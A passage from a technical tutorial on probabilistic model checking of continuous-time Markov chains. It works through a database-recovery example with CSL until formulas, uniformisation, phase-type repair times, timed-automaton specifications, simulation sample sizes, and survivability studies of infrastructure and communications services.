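The word "steady" is necessary because a gust that reversed direction could push the car out on the other side before the five seconds were over. The specification does not cover a gust of 3 metres per second, which would carry the car to the barrier in about 1.5 seconds. If the formula is false for a recorded drive, the engineer can check whether the wind fit the specification's description. If it did, the controller or the model is wrong. Otherwise, the designer expected milder weather.

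## Computing the probability of recovery by a deadline

A database keeps two copies of its data on separate disks, and one disk has just failed. A program starts rebuilding the missing copy, which takes half an hour on average. If the second disk fails before the rebuild finishes, the data are permanently lost. A designer can't guarantee that the database will have two copies again within an hour, but can calculate the probability from the rebuild and disk failure rates.

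The CTMC for the database has three states: "safe" with two copies, "repairable" with one, and "lost" with none. From the repairable state, the chain jumps to safe at rate 2 per hour and to lost at rate 0.1 per hour. Real disks fail far less often, but a high rate keeps the numbers readable.

### The formula and its meaning

CSL has state formulas, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a path. A path is one possible history of the chain, with the states it visits and the time it spends in each. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, the state formulas are:

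- "true" and any label, such as "safe".
- ¬Φ and Φ ∧ Ψ, where Φ and Ψ are state formulas.
- P≥p(ψ), which is true of a state if a path starting there satisfies the path formula ψ with probability at least p. The comparison can also be >, ≤ or <.
- S≥p(Φ), which is true if the long-run probability of being in a state that satisfies Φ is at least p. A network operator could use S<0.1 to limit how often too few routers are working.

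There are two path formulas. The "next" formula, X Φ, is true if the next state on the path satisfies Φ. The "until" formula, Φ U[a,b] Ψ, means the same as in STL but applies to a path instead of a signal.

The recovery requirement for the database is

P≥p( repairable U[0,α] safe ).

The until formula means "with probability at least p, the database becomes safe within α hours and stays repairable until then". The repairability condition matters if an operator can restore a lost database from last week's archive. A path with such a recovery would satisfy F[0,α] safe but not the until formula, because it passes through the lost state.

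CSL requires each path formula to appear directly inside P, so it can't join two path formulas with "and". The formula above also doesn't constrain the database after it first becomes safe. However, a P formula is a state formula, so it can be an operand of another until operator. For example, an engineer could ask how likely the system is to reach a state from which a prompt recovery has probability at least 0.95.

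The printed definition of until has the same "no first instant" problem that the resilience atom had in continuous time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the state at time t so that the chain is still in its old state at the instant it jumps. If the rebuild finishes at 0.4 hours, the database is repairable up to and including 0.4 and safe at every later moment. There is no first safe moment, so the until formula, read literally, is false of every path from the repairable state. Counting the instant of the jump as part of the new state fixes this. The standard algorithm already gives the intended probability, but a simulator that followed the printed definition would report 0.

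### A ceiling that no deadline can raise

For this small chain, we can find the probability by hand. To recover at around time x, the database must still be repairable at x, which has probability e^(−2.1x), and then jump to safe, which it does at rate 2. Adding up 2e^(−2.1x) over all x from 0 to α gives

(2/2.1)(1 − e^(−2.1α)).

The probability of recovery is 0.836 within one hour and 0.938 within two hours. A requirement with p = 0.9 is therefore false for a one-hour deadline but true for a two-hour deadline. With p = 0.95, the shortest acceptable deadline is about 2.85 hours.

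No deadline achieves a recovery probability of 0.99. The second disk fails before the rebuild finishes with probability 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048, so the probability of recovery can't exceed about 0.952. To reach 0.99, the designer would have to lower the disk's failure rate to about 0.02 per hour or shorten the average rebuild to about six minutes.

### From "until" to a probability at one moment

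Larger chains have no convenient formula, so a program follows a general procedure:

1. Find the states that satisfy each operand, starting with the innermost formulas.
2. Make every goal state absorbing by deleting the transitions that lead out of it. Do the same for every forbidden state, meaning one that satisfies neither operand.
3. Calculate the probability that the altered chain is in a goal state at time α.

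The second step makes the third one sufficient. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Continuous-Time Markov Chains via Sequential Bayesian Inference*, by Milios, Sanguinetti and Schnoerr (2017), divides the states into those where the formula is already true, those where it is already false and those where the outcome is still open. Once a path enters one of the first two sets, its later behaviour can't change the result. If the chain stays there, its state at time α also shows which of those two sets, if either, it has entered by then. In the original chain, a database that recovered after ten minutes and then lost another disk might be in the repairable state at one hour, so a check at that moment would miss the recovery.

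For the database, "safe" is the goal state, "lost" is the forbidden state, and "repairable" is the only state in which the outcome is undecided. The program deletes any transition from safe back to repairable, so disk failures after the rebuild do not affect the computed probability.

### Uniformisation

The remaining task is to find the probability of each state at time α, known as a transient probability. In principle, it comes from the matrix exponential e^(Qα), where Q has the jump rates off its diagonal and the negated exit rates on it. Summing the power series for this exponential is risky because its terms alternate in sign. For the database and a deadline of 20 hours, some terms are about 10^17. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the rounding errors would be larger than any probability.

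Uniformisation avoids the minus signs. It puts every state on the same clock, which rings at random with an average rate q at least as high as the largest exit rate. At each ring, a state with exit rate E makes a real jump with probability E/q and otherwise stays where it is. The number of rings by time α then follows a Poisson distribution with mean qα, whichever states the chain visits. The probability of recovery is a sum over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

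(probability of exactly i rings) × (probability of being safe after i rings).

With q = 2.1, the database example would be too easy because the first ring would always make the database either safe or lost. Larger chains usually have states with different exit rates, so in some states a ring must be able to leave the chain where it is. With q = 4, a ring makes the database safe with probability 2/4 = 0.5, makes it lost with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 and leaves it repairable with probability 0.475. The mean number of rings before a one-hour deadline is 4. The table omits some rows, but the running total includes them.

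| Rings | Probability of this many | Safe after this many | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.500 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.904 | 0.487 |
| 6 | 0.104 | 0.941 | 0.731 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.950 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.952 | 0.833 |

If the program stops after ten rings, it ignores the cases with more than ten, which have a total probability of 0.0028. Including them would raise the answer by at most that much, even if the database were safe in all of them, so the true probability lies between 0.8330 and 0.8359. The exact value is 0.8358. Including up to 17 rings brings the error below one in a million.

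The program can decide any threshold outside its error interval. The running total passes 0.8 at eight rings, which is enough to prove that a requirement with p = 0.8 is true. A threshold of 0.835 would need more terms. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' three-job queue, the probability that the queue fills within 7.5 time units is 0.6482 from the empty state, 0.6823 with one job waiting and 0.7811 with two. Only the empty state fails a requirement that this probability exceed 0.65, and an error of 0.002 could reverse that result.

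### Recovery within a window

When a requirement's interval [t₁, t₂] starts later than 0, Kwiatkowska and colleagues split the calculation at t₁. The first operand must hold until t₁, so the program makes only the states that violate it absorbing and finds the probability of being in each remaining state at t₁. It then calculates the probability of reaching the goal from each of those states within t₂ − t₁, multiplies it by the probability of being in that state at t₁, and adds up the products.

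For "repairable U[1,2] safe", the database is still repairable after one hour with probability e^(−2.1), or 0.122. If it is, it recovers within another hour with probability 0.836. The formula's probability is the product, 0.102, which equals the probability of recovering within two hours minus the probability of recovering within one.

The choice of first operand is important here. In CSL, Kwiatkowska and colleagues' requirement for a recovery between one and two hours after a shutdown is

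down → P>0.75( ¬fail U[1,2] up ).

However, a system that is up again after half an hour and stays up also satisfies the path formula, because it hasn't failed and is up at the one-hour mark. For the database, the corresponding formula "¬lost U[1,2] safe" has probability 0.938 if the rebuilt database stays safe, while the probability that recovery happens in the second hour is 0.102. A designer can exclude early recoveries by writing (¬fail ∧ ¬up) as the first operand.

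An interval that starts at the deadline and has no upper limit gives the probability of a late recovery. The probability of "repairable U[1,∞) safe" is 0.122 × 0.952, or 0.117. This is lower than the probability of missing a one-hour deadline, 0.164, because it leaves out the databases that never recover.

### What the computation costs

Each ring requires one pass over all the transitions in the chain, and the number of passes is roughly qα plus a small multiple of its square root. The fastest event in the model sets q, even if that event has little to do with recovery. Suppose the database model also includes network messages at 1,000 per second, which is 3.6 million per hour. A two-hour deadline then requires about 7.2 million passes. If the chain has five million transitions and the computer handles a billion of them per second, the calculation takes ten hours.

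Almost all of the Poisson probability lies within about 16,000 rings of the mean, so the program can ignore the weights outside that range. It still has to run the earlier passes, because it computes the probabilities after each ring from those after the previous one. A modeller can often reduce the computation more by leaving the messages out of the model, since their order of arrival hardly affects a half-hour rebuild.

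The number of states can be a harder limit. Ten independent databases with three states each have 3^10 = 59,049 joint states, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. In *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) describe uniformisation as efficient, numerically stable and able to handle chains with millions of states. For larger chains, the main alternative is to simulate many random paths and count those that recover by the deadline. For the one-hour deadline, about 5,300 runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Ten times the precision takes 100 times as many runs, whereas seven more terms reduced uniformisation's error from 0.003 to less than one in a million.

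Milios and colleagues propose a third method for systems with large populations, such as molecules in a cell. It moves forward in small time steps and approximates the population counts by a normal distribution. At each step, it removes the part of the distribution where the outcome is settled and records how much of that part met the goal. On four test systems, the method was accurate and often considerably faster than simulation. The normal approximation has no guarantee like the bound on the ignored rings, so the method is better suited to exploring a design than to certifying one.

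### Repair times that are not exponential

An exponential distribution is as poor a model of a steady-speed rebuild as it is of the ten-minute reboot, and the error can be large at the deadlines that matter. Suppose a modeller uses Erlang's method and splits the repair into ten equal exponential phases with a total mean of one hour. Each phase then has a rate of 10 per hour, and the probability that the repair finishes within two hours is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean 20 is at least 10. The table compares three repair-time distributions, all with a mean of one hour and no risk of loss.

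| Deadline | Exponential | Ten phases | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 h | 0.393 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 1 h | 0.632 | 0.542 | 1 |
| 2 h | 0.865 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 3 h | 0.950 | above 0.999 | 1 |

If the real repair time is fixed, the exponential model overestimates the probability of meeting deadlines shorter than the mean repair time and underestimates it for longer ones. For the database, the assumed shape of the repair-time distribution changes the deadline that can be met with probability 0.95 by a factor of nearly six. With a mean rebuild time of half an hour and the same risk of losing the second disk, that deadline is 2.85 hours for an exponential rebuild, about 1.1 hours for one with ten phases and half an hour for a fixed one. The ceiling on the probability is almost the same in all three cases, at 0.951 or 0.952.

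Phases don't have to be equal or occur in sequence. Nielsen and colleagues define a phase-type distribution as the time a finite Markov chain takes to reach its single absorbing state, which it must be certain to reach. The sum of two such times is also phase-type, as is the earlier or later of the two, or a random choice between them. Suppose nine repairs in ten are restarts with an exponential mean of half an hour, and the tenth needs a spare part and takes 5.5 hours on average. The overall mean is again one hour, but this two-phase model gives a 0.960 chance of recovery within five hours, whereas a single exponential gives 0.993. The single exponential overestimates the chance of meeting this long deadline because it underestimates how often repairs take much longer than average.

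Nearly fixed times need many more phases. With k equal phases, the standard deviation is the mean divided by √k, so ten phases leave a spread of 32% of the mean, and it takes 100 to reduce this to 10%. Giving one machine ten repair phases adds only nine states to the model. With five machines, each either working or under repair, the number of joint states rises from 2^5 = 32 to 11^5 = 161,051. If the machines are identical, the model can track just the number in each phase, which cuts this to 3,003 states. Each of the ten phases also has ten times the rate of the original repair, so if repair is the fastest process in the model, uniformisation needs about ten times as many passes.

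### Tools and recent advances

Engineers rarely program these calculations themselves. Two widely used tools, PRISM (by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker) and Storm, check CSL formulas on CTMCs. A designer who doesn't know which threshold to demand can replace "≥ p" with "= ?" to get the probability. This takes no extra work, because the program has to compute the probability anyway to compare it with p. Repeating the query over a range of deadlines gives a curve like the one for the database, where a ceiling is easy to see. In a 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues link the availability of such software to the wide range of applications inside and outside computer science.

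Much recent work tries to make the chain smaller. Counting identical machines by phase is an exact reduction, but in practice states are often only nearly alike. Spork and colleagues compare states using separate tolerances, ε for the jump probabilities and δ for the exit rates, because small changes in rates can have very different effects. In their example, raising one rate from 10 to 11 hardly affects the chance of reaching the goal in time, but a change of no more than 1 elsewhere in the same chain cuts the probability of jumping to the goal from 1/2 to 1/21.

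Spork and colleagues use the two tolerances to derive a limit on how much the probability of meeting a deadline can differ. If both rates in the database example were 5% higher, the limit would be 0.10 for a one-hour deadline, while the actual difference would be 0.012. For a ten-hour deadline, the limit would be 0.65 and the actual difference practically zero. They acknowledge that the limit approaches 1 as the deadline grows, and give an exact formula for cases where every rate changes by the same factor, which produces the one-hour difference of 0.012 for the database. When the rates are unknown, *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) uses Storm to divide the possible values into those that meet a threshold and those that don't, for models that can also include a choice of actions.

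*Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, by Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), lets a modeller merge states that behave differently and bounds the resulting error. In their example, which we can read as a repair, the first state leads to safe at rate 1 and to a second state at rate 1. The second state leads to safe at rate 6 and to lost at rate 2. The average wait is 1/2 in the first state and 1/8 in the second. The method averages these waits to get 5/16; averaging the exit rates instead would make the merged state too fast. It also averages the probabilities of moving to each next state, so the merged state jumps to safe at rate 2 and to lost at rate 0.4.

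Starting from the first state, the probability of being safe within one time unit is 0.740 in the original chain and 0.758 in the merged one. A requirement with p = 0.75 would therefore wrongly pass on the merged chain. With no deadline, the merged chain's probability is too low, at 0.833 instead of 0.875. An engineer therefore can't correct for the error by always adding a margin or always subtracting one.

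Hu and colleagues bound the error without calculating any recovery probability on the original chain. They separate the error of a merged group's average from the spread of its members around that average. In the example with no deadline, the first state's error of 0.042 consists of 0.017 from the average and 0.025 from the spread. A system of linear equations bounds both parts at every deadline, using two quantities per group and coefficients from the original rates. They proved all of their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the merged probability exceeds p by more than the bound, the original system also meets its requirement. Otherwise, the engineer has to divide the groups more finely and try again.

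## Requiring a lasting recovery in probabilistic terms

The database in the previous section recovers within two hours with probability 0.938, but it could lose another disk ten minutes later. An operator usually wants the restored copy to last, say for β = 24 hours. Suppose disks fail less often when no rebuild is running, so that a safe database loses disks at a rate of 0.01 per hour. It then stays safe for 24 hours with probability e^(−0.24), or 0.787.

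Because a CSL until can't take a path formula as an operand, a designer has to give "safe for the next 24 hours" a probability threshold of its own:

P≥p( repairable U[0,α] (safe ∧ P≥q(G[0,β] safe)) ).

The inner formula is short for P≤1−q(F[0,β] ¬safe), which limits the probability of leaving the safe state within β. With α = 2 and β = 24, the whole formula is true for p = 0.9 and q = 0.75, because 0.938 ≥ 0.9 and 0.787 ≥ 0.75.

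### What the two thresholds guarantee

The 0.9 in this formula applies to reaching, within two hours, a state from which the database has probability at least 0.75 of staying safe for 24 hours. It does not mean that nine disk failures in ten end in a lasting recovery. The probability that the database recovers within two hours and then stays safe for 24 is 0.938 × 0.787, or 0.738.

The formula does guarantee a joint probability of at least p·q, here 0.675. The chain reaches a qualifying state by the deadline with probability at least p. From any such state, it stays safe for β with probability at least q, however it got there, because a CTMC's future depends only on its present state. A designer who wants to guarantee a joint probability of 0.9 this way needs thresholds whose product is at least 0.9, such as 0.95 for both. This database can't meet them, and its joint probability reaches 0.9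 only if the operator cuts β to about four hours.

Donatelli, Haddad and Sproston, in *Model checking timed and stochastic properties with CSLTA*, call the inner threshold q a "fake" probability because the original requirement has only one probability. They point out that setting q to 1 doesn't help. No safe state with a positive failure rate is certain to last, so no state would qualify and the formula would be false for every p above 0. For the database, q = 0.79 is already high enough to have this effect.

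### Which states count as recovered

The inner threshold matters more when safe states have different failure rates. Suppose four in five rebuilds use a new disk and lead to a "sound" state, which fails at 0.01 per hour and lasts 24 hours with probability 0.787. The rest use a worn spare and lead to a "fragile" state, which fails at 0.05 per hour and lasts 24 hours with probability 0.301. The chain reaches the sound state within two hours with probability 0.750 and the fragile state with probability 0.188. The probability that recovery is both timely and lasting is 0.750 × 0.787 + 0.188 × 0.301, or 0.647.

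| q | States that count as recovered | Probability of reaching one in time | Best guarantee p·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.301 | sound and fragile | 0.938 | 0.283 |
| above 0.301, up to 0.787 | sound | 0.750 | 0.590 |
| above 0.787 | none | 0 | 0 |

So q determines which states count as recovered. This is useful if the operator wants to rule out worn spares altogether, but it is a poor way to measure how often recoveries last. The formula excludes fragile recoveries at q = 0.75, even those that happen to last, and counts them the same as sound ones at q = 0.3.

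A program that checks the nested formula already computes the numbers needed for the joint probability. It first computes the chance of lasting 24 hours from each safe state, then replaces each chance with 1 if it is at least q and 0 otherwise, and finally computes the chance of reaching a state marked 1 within two hours. If it kept the original chances as weights in the last step, it would get the joint probability, 0.647.

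CSL nevertheless can't express a threshold on this result. Donatelli and colleagues prove this with a family of small chains in which two successive jumps must both take the required branch, with probabilities μ and μ′. For any CSL formula, the pairs (μ, μ′) that make it true form a finite number of rectangles, such as the single rectangle "μ ≥ 0.9 and μ′ ≥ 0.75". The region where μ·μ′ ≥ 0.7 has a curved boundary, so no CSL formula matches it exactly. A designer could approximate the curve with a staircase of nested formulas joined by "or".

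### A clock that restarts at recovery

Several extensions of CSL assign a single probability to a whole sequence of events. In *Model Checking Markov Chains with Actions and State Labels*, Baier, Cloth and colleagues introduced asCSL, which describes paths with regular expressions. Each step in the expression can test the current state and specify the next action, so a designer could accept recoveries by rebuild but exclude those by a restore from the archive.

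However, an asCSL expression has one time interval for the entire sequence. Suppose a designer writes "repairable, then safe, then not safe" and requires the sequence to take at least 26 hours. A database that recovers after five hours and fails 21 hours later satisfies this requirement but misses the two-hour deadline. One that recovers after half an hour and stays safe for 25 hours violates it, although it meets both the deadline and the durability bound. Separate limits on the two phases would again require nesting.

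Donatelli and colleagues solve this problem in their logic, CSL^TA, by replacing the regular expression with a timed automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of locations and, in their version, a single clock that it can test and reset. For a lasting recovery, the automaton needs three locations:

1. "Wait" is the starting location, with the clock x at 0. If the database becomes safe while x ≤ 2, the automaton resets x to 0 and moves to "hold".
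2. In "hold", the database must stay safe. When x reaches 24, the automaton moves to "accept".
3. A path that reaches "accept" counts as a lasting recovery.

If the chain makes a jump that the automaton A can't follow, such as a late rebuild or a disk failure in "hold", the path doesn't count toward the probability. One clock can time both periods because they don't overlap. The requirement is P≥p(A), where p is the minimum probability of both recovering on time and staying recovered through "hold".

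To compute the probability, a program runs the chain and the automaton together. A state of this product consists of the chain's state, the automaton's location and the clock reading. The clock has infinitely many possible readings, but the program can divide time at the moments when the clock resets or reaches one of the automaton's constants, here 2 and 24. Between these moments the product behaves like an ordinary CTMC, so uniformisation gives the probability of each outcome. For the original database with one safe state, the results are:

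| Stretch of time | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait", x from 0 to 2 | safe in time, clock resets | 0.938 |
| | lost | 0.047 |
| | still repairable when x = 2 | 0.015 |
| "Hold", x from 0 to 2 | still safe | 0.980 |
| "Hold", x from 2 to 24 | still safe, accept | 0.803 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three favourable outcomes gives 0.738. The program splits the 24 hours at x = 2 only because 2 is one of the automaton's constants, and the split doesn't affect the result.

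In a larger model, a stretch can start in many product states. The general method analyses each of these states separately and then solves a system of linear equations, because an automaton may reset its clock repeatedly and return to earlier states. The recovery automaton has no such loops, so a program can work backwards. It first calculates the chance of lasting 24 hours from every safe state, then uses those chances as weights over the two-hour window. This takes about as long as checking the nested formula.

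### When one clock is not enough

*Model Checking of Continuous-Time Markov Chains Against Timed Automata Specifications* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2011) allows specifications with several clocks. Its example is a robot that must reach a zone within 10 time units without spending more than 2 in any grey zone. One clock times the whole journey and the other times each stay in a grey zone. A requirement to repair a system within two hours, with no stage taking more than an hour, has the same structure. With a single clock, the calculation reduces to linear equations whose coefficients are transient probabilities, so standard CTMC algorithms suffice. Using more clocks leads to a system of integral equations, which is much harder to solve.

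This gives the resilience atom an advantage over stabilisation. The atom's automaton can restart its clock at the first return. Stabilisation also accepts later returns, so its automaton needs one clock for the time since the original failure and another for the time since the latest return. For the database, accepting later returns raises the probability only from 0.738 to about 0.746, because a disk rarely fails again early enough for another rebuild to finish within the original two hours.

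### Chains of until phases

The original 1996 version of CSL allowed several untils in a row under one probability operator. The formula f₁ U[a,b] f₂ U[c,d] f₃ requires f₁ to hold until some time t₁ in the first interval, f₂ to hold from t₁ until some time t₂ in the second, and f₃ to hold at t₂. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on stratification restored the decidability of CSL, also gave an efficient approximation method for these sequences of untils. One motivation was biology, where a researcher may want the probability that the amount of a molecule goes from high to medium to low and back again.

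Both intervals count from the start of the path, which makes a durability bound awkward to state. The closest formula is

repairable U[0,2] safe U[26,26] safe.

The formula requires the database to recover within two hours and stay safe until hour 26. A database that recovers after half an hour must therefore stay safe for 25.5 hours instead of 24, so the formula's probability, 0.727, is slightly too low. Requiring safety only until hour 24 raises the probability to 0.741, which is slightly too high. In general, an end point of α + β gives a lower bound on the joint probability, and an end point of β gives an upper bound. The two are close here because the deadline is short compared with the time the database usually stays safe.

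The 1996 procedure could go wrong because it checked only that a path stayed in states that were repairable or safe. Suppose a path is repairable, then safe, then repairable again, then safe again before it reaches a final state f₃. It violates "repairable until safe until f₃" because the first safe period ends in another failure, but the old procedure could miss this. Zhang and colleagues avoid the error by combining the chain with an automaton that tracks which phase the path has reached. With k conditions in the formula, each state of the chain needs at most k copies, so the computing time grows only in proportion to k. They calculate that a one-clock automaton for the same formula can need about k² locations.

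### Nested timed operators on a random path

The most direct approach would be to write the atom itself and ask for its probability. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues do this for formulas of metric temporal logic (MTL), the forerunner of STL, in *Time-Bounded Verification of CTMCs against Real-Time Specifications*. MTL can put "always for 24 hours" inside "until within two hours" with no probability operator between them.

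The method limits the number of jumps a path can make, lists every sequence of states up to that length, and computes which waiting times make the formula true. For the database, the sequence must begin "repairable, safe", with a first wait of at most 2 hours and a second of at least 24 hours. Integrating the probability density over those waiting times gives 0.738 again.

For larger chains, the number of sequences is prohibitive. In the paper's example, the chain has 10 states and a largest exit rate of 100, and the time limit is 1,000. Keeping the error below 0.01 requires allowing for at least 738,911 jumps, and up to 10^738,911 sequences. The method's advantage is that it also covers formulas for which no deterministic automaton exists.

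Chen, Diciolla and colleagues define the state at the instant of a jump the same way Kwiatkowska and colleagues do, so the atom would again have probability 0 if copied literally.

*A Probabilistic Logic for Verifying Continuous-time Markov Chains* (Guan and Yu, 2020) also allows several timed phases, but its formulas don't describe individual paths. It applies timed untils to the probability of being in each state as it changes over time. An operator could use it to require that the database be safe with probability at least 0.9 at every moment from hour 2 to hour 26. If a failed disk always triggers another rebuild, the database meets this requirement, because its probability of being safe never drops below 0.93 in that period. Yet the probability of a timely recovery followed by 24 uninterrupted hours of safety is still only 0.738. This is the relevant figure for a user running a 24-hour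 job, whereas a user who connects at a random moment needs only the probability that the database is safe at that moment.

### Estimating the probability from simulated runs

A path of the database is also a signal that is "safe" or "not safe" at each moment, so a monitor can evaluate the atom R(2,24)(safe) on it. For paths that start when a disk has just failed, the atom is true with probability 0.738, which is also the probability of the joint event. This equality depends on lost data staying lost, because the atom has no counterpart to the condition "repairable".

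Putting "always" in front of the formula makes a larger difference. The guarded form from earlier, G(¬safe → R(2,24)(safe)), holds on a path only if every recovery on it is timely and lasting. The chance that the next ten disk failures all end in such a recovery is 0.738^10, or about 0.05, even though the same database satisfies a CSL^TA requirement that each recovery succeed with probability at least 0.7. A designer therefore needs to decide whether the threshold applies to each recovery or to the whole period of operation.

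Simulation is straightforward here because α + β time units of any path are enough to decide whether it satisfies the atom. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) defines a formula's probability as the probability of the trajectories that satisfy it, and notes that its method would work for any time-bounded language of this type that has a monitoring routine.

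Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is sufficient whatever the true probability. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

If the true probability is near 0.738, the usual normal approximation gives a smaller number. The table uses 95% confidence.

| Error | Runs, any probability | Runs, probability near 0.738 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | about 300 |
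| 0.01 | 18,445 | about 7,400 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | about 740,000 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so if an error of about 0.01 is acceptable, simulation is the practical choice when a chain is too large for uniformisation, when repair times aren't exponential, or when the requirement needs several clocks. If the program records the recovery time in each run and how long the system then stays safe, the same runs give estimates for other values of α and β, up to the length of the simulation.

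The nested formula is much harder to check by simulation. Whenever a run reaches a safe state, the program has to estimate the chance that safety will last from there, which takes another set of runs. If that chance is close to q, even a large set may not show whether the state counts as recovered.

Simulation is also a poor way to confirm very high reliability. If n runs contain no failed recovery, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Confirming a failure probability below one in a million at that confidence would take about three million runs without a failure.

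## Recovery after a disaster: three worked analyses

Engineers can also use CSL to plan for floods, attacks and other disasters. They call a system survivable if it regains a stated level of service in time after a disaster. Cloth and Haverkort (2005), in *Model checking for survivability*, expressed this idea in CSL and applied it to the Google file system. The requirement is

disaster → P≥p( F[0,α] service ),

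where "disaster" and "service" are labels that the designer attaches to states. A survivable system must satisfy the formula in every state. States without the "disaster" label satisfy it automatically, so the verdict depends on the disaster state with the lowest probability of recovery. A 0.99 chance of recovering from a power cut doesn't make up for a 0.5 chance of recovering from a flood.

The Google file system stores several copies of each piece of data on different servers. Cloth and Haverkort modelled it with a stochastic Petri net, a diagram from which a program can generate a CTMC. The diagram has places that hold tokens, and transitions that move the tokens after exponentially distributed waits. For example, a token representing a server could move from a "working" place to a "crashed" one. Each arrangement of tokens is one state of the CTMC, so a small diagram can describe thousands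 of states.

The choice of service level can matter as much as the model. Cloth's *Model Checking Survivability* starts from a definition that requires a system to provide essential services during an attack or failure and recover full service in a timely manner. Suppose all three servers that hold copies of a file crash, the copies survive on disk, and each server restarts independently at a rate of 1 per hour. Users can read the file once any server is back, which happens within an hour with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 0.950. If "service" means that all three copies are available, the probability of recovery within an hour is (1 − e^(−1))³, or 0.253, and reaching 0.95 takes about 4.1 hours. If the disaster destroyed the disks, restarting the servers would not recover the file.

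*Model Checking Algorithms for Markov Reward Models* (Cloth, 2006) restates survivability in CSRL, which extends CSL to chains that accumulate rewards or costs. An until formula in CSRL can limit both time and cost, so an operator could require recovery within four hours and within a set budget.

### Starting before or after the disaster

A survivability model can include the disaster as a random event or start just after it. *Survivability Evaluation of Gas, Water and Electricity Infrastructures* (Avritzer, Carnevali and colleagues, 2015) calls the first kind a ROOD model ("random occurrence of disasters") and the second a GOOD model ("given the occurrence of disasters"). A GOOD model needs no estimate of how often disasters happen, which Avritzer and colleagues consider a large advantage because such estimates are usually very difficult to make.

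The disadvantage of a GOOD model is that engineers can use it to analyze only the recovery. Cloth points out that with a ROOD model they can also specify constraints on long-run behavior. For example, if the database never loses data permanently, the earlier rates of 2 rebuilds and 0.01 disk failures per hour imply that it is safe 2/2.01, or 99.5%, of the time. Engineers need the disk failure rate to calculate this share.

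Both kinds of model give the same probability of recovery if they contain the same events between the disaster and the return of service. The standard algorithm ignores any disaster after service returns. An engineer can therefore use a ROOD model to answer a GOOD question by starting the calculation in a disaster state.

However, a GOOD model still has to include failures that could happen during recovery. In the original database example, the second disk could fail during the rebuild. If the designer left this failure out because the disaster had already happened, the computed probability of recovery within two hours would rise from 0.938 to 0.982. The ceiling of 0.952 would also disappear, and the computed probability would approach 1 as the deadline grew.

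### A communications service and its repairs

Calder and Sevegnani (2016), in *Stochastic model checking for predicting component failures and service availability*, studied a communications service on which a large organisation's main safety-critical system depends. Some component is almost always broken, and the organisation wanted to know how urgent each repair was. The service has 35 sectors, and Calder and Sevegnani concentrated on those with three sites. Each site has a transmitter and a receiver, each with a backup. A flood or a power failure can also disable a whole site. A sector loses service only when all three of its sites are down, which the organisation regards as catastrophic.

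For each pair of channels, the model records how many are working, faulty or under maintenance. These counts and the condition of the site's surroundings give 73 possible states per site and 73³ = 389,017 per sector. The sector has no service in 166,375 of them. This is a ROOD model, in which failures and repairs keep occurring, but Calder and Sevegnani usually start their calculations from a state where something has already failed.

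The estimated rates for one sector come from a year of its incident records, from February 2012 to February 2013. The records contained 61 alarms, 24 of which concerned a site's surroundings. The mean time between failures was 452 hours and the mean repair time was 18 hours. No site suffered a major failure that year, so the estimated rate of major failures, one every 11.33 years, is based on older records.

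The records didn't distinguish quick repairs, usually done remotely, from slow ones. Engineers had estimated that quick repairs outnumbered slow ones by about 3 to 1. Calder and Sevegnani counted anything over two hours as slow and obtained a ratio of 6.6 to 1. But their list of fitted values gives the share of quick repairs as 15%, which would make them the less common kind. Anyone reusing the model would need to resolve this discrepancy first, because the share of quick repairs affects how fast a sector recovers.

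According to the model, the sector is fully working 88.46% of the time, compared with 86.54% in the records. Calder and Sevegnani acknowledge that this agreement is unsurprising, since the rates came from the same records. The modelled share of time without service is about 10^(−10), or one hour in 1.1 million years.

That last figure depends on the three sites failing independently. If a single event disabled all three for nine hours once a century, the share would be about 10^(−5), or 100,000 times as high. One year of records can't rule out such an event. Even within a site, the recorded faults in the main and backup channels were not independent. Calder and Sevegnani suspect that network failures affect both channels at once, although the way staff recorded the faults may also contribute.

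### Which repair should come first

To decide how urgent a repair is, Calder and Sevegnani calculate the probability that the sector loses service within the next t hours. In one scenario, all three sites are working with reduced redundancy, and the organisation will accept a probability of at most 0.004.

| Situation | When the probability passes 0.004 |
|---|---|
| Three weakened sites, mean repair time 20 hours | after 20 hours |
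| Three weakened sites, mean repair time 15 hours | after 34 hours |
| One site fully repaired, two weakened | not within 48 hours |

Shortening the mean repair time by five hours therefore gives the organisation 14 more hours, while fully repairing one site removes the urgency for at least two days. The probability covers the whole period from the present to hour t, so it can only rise with t, and passing 0.004 at hour 20 doesn't mean hour 21 is more dangerous than hour 19.

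Counting the failures left before a loss of service is a poor way to set priorities. Calder and Sevegnani compare a sector two events away from losing service with one four events away. The probability of losing service within 48 hours is 0.0000225 for the first and 0.00033 for the second, almost 15 times as high, because each of the four events is more likely.

Maintenance costs rise in proportion to the number of sites, but a sector with four sites is hardly safer than one with three. This comparison also assumes that sites fail independently. If most of the remaining risk came from an event that disabled every site, even the third site might add less protection than the model shows.

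### Recovering the service

Once a sector has lost service, the survivability requirement is

noservice → P≥p( F[0,α] ¬noservice ).

Calder and Sevegnani print "≤" where their explanation requires "≥", so a system that never recovered would satisfy the printed formula. Without the premise "noservice", a sector that still has service would get a meaningless score of 1, because it satisfies F[0,α] ¬noservice immediately.

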